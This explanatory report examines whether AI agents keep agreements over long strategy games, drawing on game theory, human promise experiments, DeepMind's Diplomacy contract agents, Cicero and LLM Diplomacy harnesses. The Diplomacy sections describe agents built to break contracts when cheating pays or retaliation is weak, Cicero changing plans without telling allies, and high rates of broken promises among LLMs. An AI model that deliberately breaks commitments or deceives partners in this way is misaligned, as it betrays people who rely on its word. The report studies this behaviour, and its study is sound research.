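# Whether AI agents keep agreements made many turns earlier in long strategy games

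## What keeping an agreement means, and what game theory predicts

AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses actions over many steps, and some of them now bargain with people or with one another. Researchers often study this bargaining in strategy games. In Diplomacy, the best known of these, seven players negotiate in private, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once, and the rules don't require anyone to do what they said. An agreement (or commitment) is one agent's stated undertaking to another party to do something later, or to refrain from it. In a long game, it may have to last for dozens of turns while the position changes, rivals make better offers, and new text accumulates after the conversation that produced it. Whether agents keep their word depends partly on incentives, which game theory has studied for decades. It also depends on memory, where game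 theory offers little help because it normally assumes that players remember every move.

### Four ways an agreement can end

Suppose two players, Red and Blue, share a border, and on turn 3 they agree not to attack each other before turn 20. If neither attacks through turn 19, they have kept the agreement. Now suppose that on turn 12 a third power begins to collapse, and Blue, wanting more freedom to act, asks Red to move the date up to turn 15. If Red consents, they have renegotiated, and an attack on turn 15 doesn't break the agreement. Red could also release Blue from its promise entirely. Only Red can do this, because Blue made the promise to Red. If Blue merely announces that it no longer feels bound, that warns Red but doesn't cancel the promise.

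Now suppose that Blue attacks on turn 14 without asking. The attack is a deliberate breach if Blue weighed the truce against an undefended province and attacked anyway. It is a lapse if the truce played no part in the choice, either because it was missing from whatever Blue consults before moving, or because it was there but Blue failed to connect it with the order it was writing. Red sees the same attack in both cases, but they need different remedies. A heavier penalty might deter a deliberate breach but would not prevent a lapse. A reminder on turn 13 would probably prevent a lapse, but it would add nothing if Blue already had the truce in mind and planned to break it.

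(Some promises are bad from the start. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise things they have no means of doing, where the gap between word and deed already exists when the agent speaks.)

The promise-to-performance interval is the number of turns between making a promise and having to act on it. If Blue promises on turn 3 to send a fleet on turn 20, the interval is 17 turns. The interval is harder to define for a truce that lasts from turn 4 to turn 19, because the promise binds on every one of those turns. The relevant interval ends on the turn when attacking first becomes attractive. If Red's border is well defended until turn 14, Blue's restraint on turns 4 to 13 is almost no evidence that the promise affected its behavior, since Blue would have stayed at home without one.

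### What the agent has in front of it

A language-model agent, as researchers usually build one, does not carry a memory of a truce from turn to turn as a person does. On each turn, a surrounding program, often called a harness, sends the model a text containing the rules, the current position, some of the past moves and messages, and perhaps notes the agent wrote earlier. The model returns its messages or orders, the game advances, and the harness assembles a new text for the next turn. The model does not change between calls, so a truce made on turn 3 can influence turn 14 only if the turn-14 text includes it and the model applies it when choosing its orders.

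The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account when it produces its next output, limits how much the harness can include. Designers often include much less. In repeated games, the main setting is the history length, the number of past rounds the agent sees when it decides.

Two Diplomacy set-ups illustrate how an agent's ability to recall an agreement depends on what its prompt includes. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes a harness that gives the agent unit positions, earlier orders and their outcomes, its goals, a label for its relationship with other powers (on a scale from Enemy to Ally) and a private diary. If the agent recorded a truce from turn 3 in its diary, that entry might still be available later. Otherwise, the only trace of the truce might be the label "Ally", which conveys goodwill but no date. The prompt template in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation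 Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) has slots for the previous turn's dialogue, the most recent orders and the state of the board. If an agent saw only the last turn's dialogue and nobody had mentioned the truce since turn 3, it could keep the truce only by luck.

Summaries can also lose the terms of an agreement. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents gave each other player a trust score from 1 to 5 and a brief written assessment after every round, then used both to plan the next round. A score of 2 indicates that something went wrong, but not what the other player had promised.

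There is little good evidence on how badly an agent does without its notes. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), researchers switched off the external store that held an agent's commitments during interactive puzzle games, and the measured rate at which it abandoned its plan rose from 0 to 1. That comparison rests on two usable runs, and the agent had committed only to its own plan, not to a partner.

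Even with the promise in its text, an agent may not act on it. Psychologists use the term prospective memory for carrying out an earlier intention at the right moment without a reminder, which differs from reciting the intention when asked. On turn 14, an agent might correctly answer that it has a truce with Red and still write an order that violates the truce.

### When a promise is worth keeping

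This analysis first assumes that both players remember everything. In most strategy games, their promises are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't reduce a player's payoff and no rule enforces them. The announcements by Shi and colleagues' agents were cheap talk, and each agent either followed its announcement or didn't within the same round. A binding agreement is one that the rules or an outside party enforce. If the game software rejected any attack order between Red and Blue before turn 20, their truce would be binding, and the game couldn't show whether they would keep it by choice.

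Cheap talk matters most in social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. With commonly used payoffs (Red's first in each cell) it looks like this:

| | Blue cooperates | Blue defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Red cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Red defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game is played once, Blue does better by defecting whatever Red does, getting 5 instead of 3 if Red cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if Red defects. A promise to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs, so Blue still has a reason to defect after making one.

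Repetition does change the calculation. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one, and suppose that Red cooperates until Blue defects and then defects for ever. If Blue keeps its promise in every round, it expects

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

If Blue breaks it now, it gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round:

$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when $3 \ge 5(1-\delta) + \delta$, which gives δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the cheater's payoff in the round it cheats and its payoff in each later round. At δ = 0.5 the game lasts only two rounds on average, so the requirement is not demanding.

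The formula does not include the promise itself, but talk can help players in a repeated game settle on the better of the equilibria available to them. Always defecting is also an equilibrium at any value of δ, because neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. Meeting the condition therefore does not guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from many laboratory experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) and found that people cooperate more often where an equilibrium can support it, but that many still don't.

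The calculation also assumes that Red can retaliate, which is a weak assumption in a war game. A prisoner's dilemma resets after each round, whereas a successful surprise attack takes away the armies the victim would retaliate with. Suppose Red retaliates with probability r, and otherwise Blue goes on earning 3 a round. The condition for keeping the truce becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + r). The threshold is still 0.5 if retaliation is certain, but it rises to 0.67 if the chance is even. As r approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, and no prospect of future play is enough. A truce is therefore at greater risk when one side has become too weak to retaliate or its armies are busy elsewhere.

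A known last round also undermines cooperation. In that round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players defect. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, predicts that players will never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. People do cooperate less when the end is fixed than when it is uncertain, but the effect is weaker than the argument implies. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared laboratory games that continued at random with games of fixed length, and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism.

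Cooperation unravels completely only if each player expects the other to reason the same way. Against a more trusting partner, who cooperates until the other player defects, a selfish player does better by waiting. With ten rounds left, breaking the promise now earns 5 + 9 = 14 points, while cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 27 + 5 = 32. A selfish player who waits therefore behaves exactly like an honest one until the last round. This is the main reason to expect breaches late in a game, and it means that a test that stops halfway will make agents look more reliable than they are. The pattern also appears in simulated supply contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, acting as the customer, typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived.

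The truce between Red and Blue has a last round, turn 19, even if the game goes on to turn 60, because either player may attack from turn 20. If Blue expects an attack on turn 20, it has a reason to strike on turn 19. If Red foresees that, it has a reason to strike on turn 18. By this logic, putting an end date in an agreement makes it clearer but also more likely to be broken as the date approaches, unless the players still have something to gain from each other afterwards.

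### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

Carrying out a threat of permanent retaliation lowers Red's score as much as Blue's, from 3 points a round to 1. If Blue cheats once and then proposes that they go back to cooperating, Red gains by agreeing. If Blue can foresee that, the threat won't deter it from cheating.

Farrell and Maskin (1989) turned this objection into a formal test in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a plan for the whole repeated game, including what happens after every possible violation, from which no single player ever wants to depart. Its continuations are the courses of play it prescribes after each possible history. Such a plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for both players than another. Permanent retaliation fails this test because one of its continuations is endless mutual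 defection, and both players prefer the continuation in which they cooperate.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives the test, but with a different punishment. After Blue cheats, Blue must cooperate while Red defects, and then both return to cooperation. During this penance Red earns 5, so it has no wish to cancel. With the payoffs above and one round of penance, Blue gains 2 points by cheating and loses 3 in the next round if there is one, so honesty pays when δ is at least 2/3. Blue must also be willing to serve the sentence. Refusing gains it 1 point now (1 instead of 0) and postpones the return to cooperation by a round, at an expected cost of 3δ, so Blue will serve it whenever δ is at least 1/3. The binding figure is 2/3, against 0.5 for a threat that nobody expects anyone to cancel. (Two rounds of penance would bring it down to about 0.58, and the limit would then be Blue's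 willingness to sit through them.)

Cooperation is harder to sustain in other games. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms competing on price, an arrangement that captures all the available profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets almost a third of it. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no cooperation survives because there is no way to hurt one player without hurting the other. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in one step of Farrell and Maskin's proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. Theorists also disagree about what players can be expected to renegotiate. If an offer to cancel a punishment is itself a move in the game, players can follow a norm that penalises whoever makes the offer, and *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* shows that renegotiation-proof outcomes always exist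 under its own definition.

This bears on language-model agents because most of them can keep sending messages after a breach, and apologizing is as easy as making the original promise. An agent therefore has more incentive to cheat if the others forgive readily. Penance also requires more memory than permanent retaliation. Both sides must remember who cheated and whether that agent has completed its punishment, whereas permanent retaliation requires them to remember only that someone cheated.

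### Why people keep promises at a cost

The analysis above assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. But people often keep promises even when no future round is at stake, and economists have studied why.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) used a trust game that each pair of students played once. Player A could stay out, giving both players $5, or go in. If A went in, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or choose "Roll", which paid B $10 and gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. A selfish B would never roll. Without messages, 44% of Bs rolled, compared with 67% when B could first write to A. Messages from A to B had no such effect. Across this game and a version that paid more if A stayed out, 79% of Bs who made a promise rolled, compared with 33% of those who could have made one but didn't. This gap may overstate the effect of promising, because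 people who already intend to cooperate could be more likely to promise.

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is guilt aversion: people dislike falling short of what they believe others expect of them. Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thinks it is that B will roll. Rolling is worth $10 to A on average, so B lets A down by 10τ by not rolling. If B's sensitivity to guilt is γ, B rolls when 14 − 10γτ < 10. On this account, a promise works by raising τ, so even cheap talk can change B's choice.

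Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, saw that the same data would appear if people liked keeping their word. To separate the two explanations, the experiment let pairs of students exchange messages and then secretly gave half of the deciding players a new partner, whose earlier conversation they could read. The new partner might expect cooperation just as strongly, but because of someone else's promise. Deciders who had made a promise cooperated 73% of the time with the person they had promised, and 54% of the time with a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. Their beliefs about what the partner expected hardly differed between the two cases, which suggests that people prefer to keep their own word.

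In *Promises and partner-switch*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2023) then applied the partner switch to the original trust game, where only one side writes messages, and found the opposite result.

| Share of promise-givers who cooperated | Vanberg (messages both ways) | Di Bartolomeo and colleagues (one-way messages) |
|---|---|---|
| With the person they had promised | 73% | 74% |
| With a stranger who held another person's promise | 54% | 70% |
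| With a stranger who held no promise | 52% | 59% |

They suggest that the two experiments measured different things. Vanberg's students could promise each other the same thing, which made their promises something like a bargain, and people seem to honour a bargain for its own sake. People seem to keep a one-sided promise because of the expectations it raises, and Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied those expectations directly and also found that they matter. *Promises or Agreements* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that fits this reading, in which people were most inclined to keep a promise when the other side had promised in return. The truce between Red and Blue is an agreement of this mutual kind. However, these experiments involved students and small sums, and the distinction between agreements and promises was an interpretation made after the results.

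In nearly all of these experiments, the promise and the choice were minutes apart. The exception is Ederer and Schneider's *Trust and Promises over Time*, which used a similar trust game with 707 students in Zurich and New Haven. Some second movers chose immediately, some within a day of leaving the laboratory, and some three weeks later. Each made ten choices, one of which counted. Being able to send a message raised the number of cooperative choices by 1.80 when people chose immediately and by 1.77 when they chose after three weeks. Nobody reminded them of what they had written. When asked afterwards to reproduce the message, about 90% of the three-week group got its type right (a promise or something else).

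The data are too imprecise to rule out a substantial decline in the effect of promises over three weeks, even though the averages suggest that it doesn't fade. The standard error on the difference between the immediate and the three-week effect is about 0.87 choices, roughly half the size of the effect itself. The participants also had only one promise to remember, a fixed date on which to act, and money waiting for them if they came back. Ederer and Schneider cite a study of open-ended pledges to give blood, in which almost everyone reneged. A long game with many players also offers many plausible excuses for breaking a promise. In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, Grubiak finds that people keep promises at a high rate when they would plainly be to blame for breaking them, but that a significant number stop when they have a plausible excuse.

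We have no good reason to assume that any of these motives carries over to a language model. A model might keep a promise because its training rewarded honesty, because it is continuing the kind of text in which people keep promises, or because it calculated that keeping the promise was to its advantage. The difference in memory is clearer. Most of Ederer and Schneider's participants could still recall their promises three weeks after making them, without a reminder, but an agent whose prompt includes only the previous turn has no record of a promise made two turns ago.

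### What the interval does to a measurement

Suppose an agreement survives each turn with probability 0.98. A study that checks promises one turn after the agents make them will find 2% of them broken, and the agents may well look reliable. But about 72% of the agreements would still stand after 16 turns, and about 55% after 30.

Converting survival over many turns to a per-turn rate makes studies easier to compare. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script* (2026) tested six models as narrators of interactive stories and measured how long each went without breaking a commitment made in the story. The best of them, GPT-5.2 (since superseded), had a survival rate of 42% after 20 turns. If the risk was the same on every turn, that is a per-turn survival rate of about 0.958, which looks much better but describes the same result. However, these commitments were to keeping a story consistent, and 40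 to 68% of the failures were contradictions of established facts, so the figure is at best a loose guide to how well models keep promises between players.

The assumption of constant risk is also nearly always wrong. Suppose one agent breaks 2% of its remaining agreements every turn, while another keeps them all for 29 turns and breaks 45% on the thirtieth. Both end up keeping about 55%, but a test that stopped at turn 29 would give the second agent a perfect score. Assuming constant risk can also underestimate how many agreements will last. If half of them never fail and the other half each have a 96% chance of surviving each turn, the loss on the first turn is again 2%, but about 65% remain after 30 turns, because the agreements that can fail make up a shrinking share of those left.

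The shape of the curve is therefore more informative than any single point on it. Agents should deliberately break agreements more often near the end of the game, or when a partner becomes too weak to retaliate. Lapses from forgetting should jump once a promise is no longer in the text the agent sees. If that text covers only the last ten rounds and the agent keeps no notes, the jump should come shortly after the promise is ten rounds old, whatever the incentives are.

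Published rates also need careful reading, because researchers count different things. The follow-through rate is the share of agreements that an agent acted on as agreed. The break rate is the share of promises or announcements that its later action contradicted, for whatever reason. The two need not add up to 100%. If players carry out 60 of a hundred agreements, renegotiate 15, breach 10 on purpose and let 15 lapse, the follow-through rate is 60% and the break rate is 25%. An LLM judge often does the counting. This is a language model that labels other models' messages or actions, for example as a promise kept or broken. A judge that reads one turn at a time will miss a promise made in turn 3 when it labels a later action. If players agree a truce in turn 3 and renegotiate it in turn 12, a judge that reads only the first of those turns will score the truce as broken.

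Even an accurate break rate doesn't show whether the agent cheated or forgot. Shi and colleagues had each agent write a private plan before its public announcement, then checked whether the plan already contained the deviation. They caution that the plan is also model-generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the action. When the agreement was made many turns earlier, researchers can also rerun the turn. They can put the truce back into Blue's text on turn 14, change nothing else, and see whether Blue still attacks. If it does, forgetting was not the cause. If it doesn't, forgetting is the more likely explanation, though a reminder can also make the promise seem more important to the agent.

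## Systems built to play Diplomacy

Researchers were already writing programs to play Diplomacy in the 1980s. The two projects most relevant to this report are from 2022. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a family of negotiating agents, and Meta built Cicero, which negotiated with people in English. AI has since advanced far beyond both, but they are still useful because their designers published how each system chooses moves after making an agreement. We can therefore often look up why a promise failed.

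### What a promise is worth under the rules

The seven players each run a European power and compete for 34 supply centers on a map of 75 regions. A player who controls 18 wins outright. Players negotiate on every spring and fall turn, then give one order to each of their units. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water.

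Promises are valuable in Diplomacy because players can support each other's attacks. One unit attacking another normally fails, because equal forces produce a standoff. A supporting unit breaks the tie, and it may belong to a different player. Suppose Germany wants to move an army from Munich into Burgundy, where France has an army, and England promises support from Belgium. If England keeps its word, Germany takes Burgundy. If England orders its army to do something else, the attack fails, and the rules impose no penalty on England. Germany learns that the promise was broken only when everyone's orders are revealed.

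A promise of support usually applies to the turn in which the player makes it. Truces, alliances and demilitarized zones (regions that both sides agree to leave empty) can last for years of game time, so keeping them depends much more on memory. The 2022 systems handled promises about the coming move far better than they handled truces.

### DeepMind's one-turn contracts

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents that had learned to play Diplomacy without communicating and gave them two ways to make formal contracts. The agents used no natural language.

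Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of agents can make one contract, called Peace, which takes effect if both propose it. Neither agent may then move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes every order both agents will give. Each agent offers one contract to each of the others, then picks a single contract from those it has offered or received. A contract takes effect only if both parties pick it.

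To decide what to sign, the agents simulate the next turn with and without the contract and estimate how each outcome changes the chances of winning. Under Propose-Choose they look for the contract that maximizes

$$(d_1 - d_1^0)(d_2 - d_2^0)$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two agents' chances of winning with the contract and $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ are their chances without it. This is the Nash bargaining solution, and it favors deals that the other side has a reason to accept. A contract that adds 3 percentage points to each agent's chances (product 9) beats one that adds 5 to the proposer's and 1 to the partner's (product 5).

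For simplicity, Kramár and colleagues limited all these contracts to the coming turn. Agents therefore never have to keep an agreement for longer than one turn, and two agents that stay at peace for fifty turns have made fifty separate contracts.

When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won more often than agents that could not communicate, and contracts that fixed every order helped most. Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts, and built two kinds of agent that did so. The Simple Deviator signs contracts and then chooses its orders as if it had signed nothing. The Conditional Deviator deliberately breaks a contract whenever it expects to gain by doing so. To decide, it assumes that its partner will comply and compares the best order that honors the contract with the best order overall.

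The Simple Deviator and the Conditional Deviator both did better than agents that kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often. The Simple Deviator's success is more surprising because it doesn't try to exploit its partners. It presumably gains because the contract restrains them but not itself. A developer who selected agents by win rate alone would have had no reason to make it keep track of its contracts.

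Two kinds of defensive agent check after each turn whether their partners kept their agreements. A Binary Negotiator makes no further contracts with an agent that has cheated it. A Sanctioning Agent goes further by choosing, for the rest of the game, the orders that maximize its own chance of winning minus the cheater's. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents.

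Kramár and colleagues tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six Sanctioning Agents. This Learned Deviator honors every contract until a turn when the immediate gain from cheating is above one threshold and the other agents' capacity to retaliate is below another. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and played more than 40,000 games with each.

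| | Mutual Proposal (Peace) | Propose-Choose (all orders fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate with binding contracts, relative to silent agents | up to 1.56 times | up to 2.49 times |
| Best Learned Deviator's win rate, relative to Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |
| Average turn of the breach, in games that had one | 82 of 101 | 93 of 110 |
| Contracts the Learned Deviator honored | 99.8% | 99.7% |

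The Learned Deviator breaks its contract late in the game, on turn 82, as the theory of repeated games would lead us to expect. But that contract is as recent as all the others, so the breach does not come long after the promise.

The 99.8% also depends on what counts as one agreement. Suppose two agents agree to peace on each of 82 consecutive turns, and one of them attacks on the last. By Kramár and colleagues' method, they have kept 81 of 82 contracts, a follow-through rate of 98.8%. A person in the victim's position would probably call this one alliance that ended in betrayal. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of whether an agent would keep a truce agreed on turn 3 and meant to last until turn 20.

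The punishment result has limits too. Punishing a cheater leaves the punisher worse off, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start cheating. The protocols also give a cheater no way to apologize or propose a fresh start, so the experiments don't test Farrell and Maskin's objection to permanent punishment, which is that both sides would rather cancel it.

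### How Cicero matched its messages to its moves

Unlike DeepMind's agents, Cicero could talk freely. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero's language model, which had 2.7 billion parameters and which Meta trained on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games. Meta wanted the model to describe whatever plan it received. Imitating the messages would not have been enough, because the people who wrote them sometimes lied and often changed their minds after writing.

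The researchers labeled each message in the training data with an "intent", meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. A separate model inferred these orders from the conversation. To keep lies from distorting the inferred orders, the researchers discarded the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. They estimated a turn's dishonesty by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn. The language model then learned to write messages that fitted a given intent.

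During a game, Cicero went through the following steps:

1. A planning module predicted the other players' orders from the board and the conversations, and chose the best orders for Cicero in response.
2. The module combined these with the orders that Cicero would like the recipient to give, chosen from those the recipient might plausibly accept, and passed both to the language model as the intent.
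3. The language model drafted messages, and a set of filters rejected those that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or gave away too much.
4. Cicero planned again after every message it sent or received, and at the deadline it played its latest plan.

A message about the current turn was therefore meant to describe the orders Cicero was planning when it sent the message. The match wasn't perfect, as the filter for contradictions caught about 65% of the messages that clashed with the plan in a validation test.

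What Cicero had already said carried little weight when it chose its final orders. It picked the set of orders $a$ with the highest value of

$$u(a) + 0.003\,\ln \tau(a)$$

Here $u(a)$ is Cicero's expected final score, on a scale where all seven players' scores add up to 1, and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human player would give those orders after the same conversations. A promise could affect the choice only through $\tau$. If a promise made the agreed orders a hundred times as likely as some alternative, it would give them an advantage of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, over that alternative. Cicero would still break the promise if the alternative's expected score was higher by more than 1.4 percentage points of the total, of which an average player gets 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the $\tau$ term is small, and say that it made Cicero favor actions consistent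 with its dialogue when several actions had similar values.

The other term, $u$, gave Cicero hardly any reason to keep a promise for the sake of its reputation. The model that estimated $u$ received the board and recent orders but no messages. Two games that reached the same position through the same recent orders therefore got the same value, even if Cicero had betrayed an ally in one and attacked a declared enemy in the other. Bakhtin and colleagues also state that Cicero did not model how its dialogue might affect its relationships over the course of a game.

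Cicero still outscored its human opponents, averaging 25.8% against their 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. It played 40 games anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that one of their opponents was an AI. Conversation improved its coordination within a turn. The orders it would have given before any conversation included or matched about 2.1 coordinated support moves per game, compared with 2.6 for its orders after conversation and 3.5 for the human players.

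### What became of Cicero's older promises

League games ended after eight game years, or sixteen turns with negotiation, so a promise could have been up to fifteen turns old when it fell due. Cicero had no mechanism for keeping a promise that long. Its planner chose orders only for the current turn. A model trained to imitate people filled in some likely orders up to the next movement turn so that the language model could discuss future moves. When Cicero told an ally what it would do next season, the message described what a human player might do in its place, which the planner had not yet decided to do. Next season, the planner chose new orders based on the new board.

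Cicero's language model could still read an old message for a while, because its input included the conversations with all six opponents, together with the board and recent orders. But that input was limited to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. Even at 15 tokens each, these would fill more than twice the available space, so by the end of a typical game the input could not have included all of Cicero's promises. The model that supplied $\tau$ had the same limit.

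Giving past talk more weight would have caused a different problem. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which a model that only imitated people was playing England and was 94% likely to send an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had never agreed to do, the probability of the move to Belgium became 85%. In human games, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so the model treated this one as evidence of an agreement. Cicero's planner removed this weakness by letting expected score override the conversation, but this also left real agreements with little influence on its moves. Cicero had no record of agreements separate from the chat, which would have distinguished real ones from invented ones.

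### Whether Cicero was honest

Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design supports this description reasonably well if honesty means that a message matches the speaker's plan at the time. Cicero did withhold information, because one filter rejected messages that would help an opponent at Cicero's expense. It also contradicted itself at times. In one test game, Cicero, as Austria, asked whether Italy could move an army to Venice but later said that it was "not a fan" of the move, and Italy pointed out that the idea had been Cicero's.

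An ally needs to know what Cicero will do, and Cicero's plan can change between its message and the deadline for orders. Suppose Cicero tells Germany that it will support an attack, France then makes a better offer, and Cicero changes its orders without telling Germany. A defender of Cicero could say that the message was true when Cicero sent it.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) count an unannounced change of plan as a broken commitment and a form of deception, whatever the speaker intended, because the other player keeps relying on the original plan. People do this too. In one game the researchers studied, a human player agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked that message as truthful, and then moved in.

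Wongkamjan and colleagues seem to be right about promises, even if "deception" is a strong word for breaking them. A promise is useful because it limits what the speaker does after its plans change. The defense that Cicero's plan had changed also gets weaker as the time between promise and action gets longer. Cicero replanned after every message, so this defense would excuse almost any breach of a promise about an event several turns away.

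It's harder to say whether such a breach was deliberate. Cicero's planner used the conversation only to estimate which orders a human player would be more likely to give after it, and then usually chose orders by their expected score. Unlike the Conditional Deviator, it didn't consider a promise and choose to break it.

### Cicero against people who knew it was playing

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that some players were AI. Cicero won 20 of them. Before each round of talks, the human players entered the orders they planned to give, and they marked each message they sent or received as truthful or a lie. The researchers also built a program that extracts promised moves from messages and compares them with the final orders. They counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move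 that had not been in its original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.8% (53 of 6,960) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% (77 of 13,319) | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The persuasion result is stronger, at least between people, whose attempts to persuade each other succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's attempts to persuade them. The difference in broken commitments is doubtful. The percentages are shares of all messages, including small talk and questions, so they don't measure how often commitments were broken. Cicero also wrote about twice as many messages per player as people did, which lowers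 its percentage. The program flagged about 1.3 broken commitments per player per game for Cicero and 1.4 for humans.

In a sample checked by experts, only 20 of the 39 messages the program flagged were real breaches, and it missed another 8. Some of the errors came from misreading conditional promises. For example, when Italy promised to retreat if it lost Serbia, the program recorded a promise to move to Serbia.

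The human players, however, thought Cicero was less honest than other people. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These judgments weren't reliable, since players caught only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. People also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge, which would mean they saw little risk in breaking promises to it.

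Cicero's victories don't show that keeping promises helps an agent win, either. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues varied what some of the copies could say. Copies that could exchange only messages about game actions finished with 0.2 more supply centers than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers. Cicero won mainly through its tactics, so its record is weak evidence of how good an ally it was.

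The program's most serious limitation for older promises is that it looks back only as far as the previous message and recognizes promises about specific moves but not alliances. In one game, France and Germany discussed demilitarizing their border over a long conversation, and Germany then moved into the Ruhr. Wongkamjan and colleagues cite this as a case their method can't detect. Their figures would also omit a truce broken by an attack after ten turns, unless the players happened to restate it as a specific move just before the attack.

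## General-purpose language models in Diplomacy and other long games

Cicero's planner chose the orders, and its language model only described them. In many newer agents, a general-purpose language model does both jobs. No formula like Cicero's limits how much weight it can give to a promise. But it also has no planner to write legal orders, so it can break a promise by mistake if it writes an illegal one.

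### From a promise to an order

In June 2025 Every, a newsletter and software company, launched a version of Diplomacy in which language models play all seven powers. According to the launch page, *AI Diplomacy*, one aim was to learn whether models built as faithful assistants would keep their word when competing. The game's developer, Alex Duffy, and six colleagues described the harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published in March 2026.

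In the standard test, the model under study plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, play the other powers. The players exchange three rounds of messages before each set of orders. A game runs until somebody wins or the game year 1925 ends, so it can include up to 50 turns with negotiation.

After each negotiation, Duffy and colleagues have the agent write a private diary entry that summarizes what the players agreed, lists the orders it plans to give, and states whether it intends to keep its promises. They warn it that it won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so it has to pass on anything important to its "future self". The order prompt includes the current round's messages, but it includes an older truce only if the agent recorded it in its own notes.

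Giving the agent more history isn't an easy remedy. When Duffy and colleagues removed the record of past orders from the order prompt, Devstral-Small's orders succeeded more often, apparently because it had been copying what players did in earlier rounds. The standard prompt also urges agents to expand aggressively and avoid leaving units in place, which gives them little encouragement to respect a peaceful border.

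### Which promises the agents broke

Duffy and colleagues measured reliability by tracking four models, all since superseded, over eight games each. They used two copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as judges. One looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into four types. The other compared each promise with France's next set of orders and decided whether France had kept it.

The check covers only the next orders, so it never tests whether a promise is kept more than one turn later. Like Wongkamjan and colleagues' program, the judge would miss an attack that broke an older promise, unless France had repeated the promise just beforehand. If France promises a fleet for next year, the judge may also wrongly record a broken promise because this season's orders include no fleet.

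The mean break rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, and it varied even more between types of promise:

| Promises broken | Neutrality (staying out of a conflict) | Defense (non-aggression or protection) | Offense (joint attacks) | Support for another player's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
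| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

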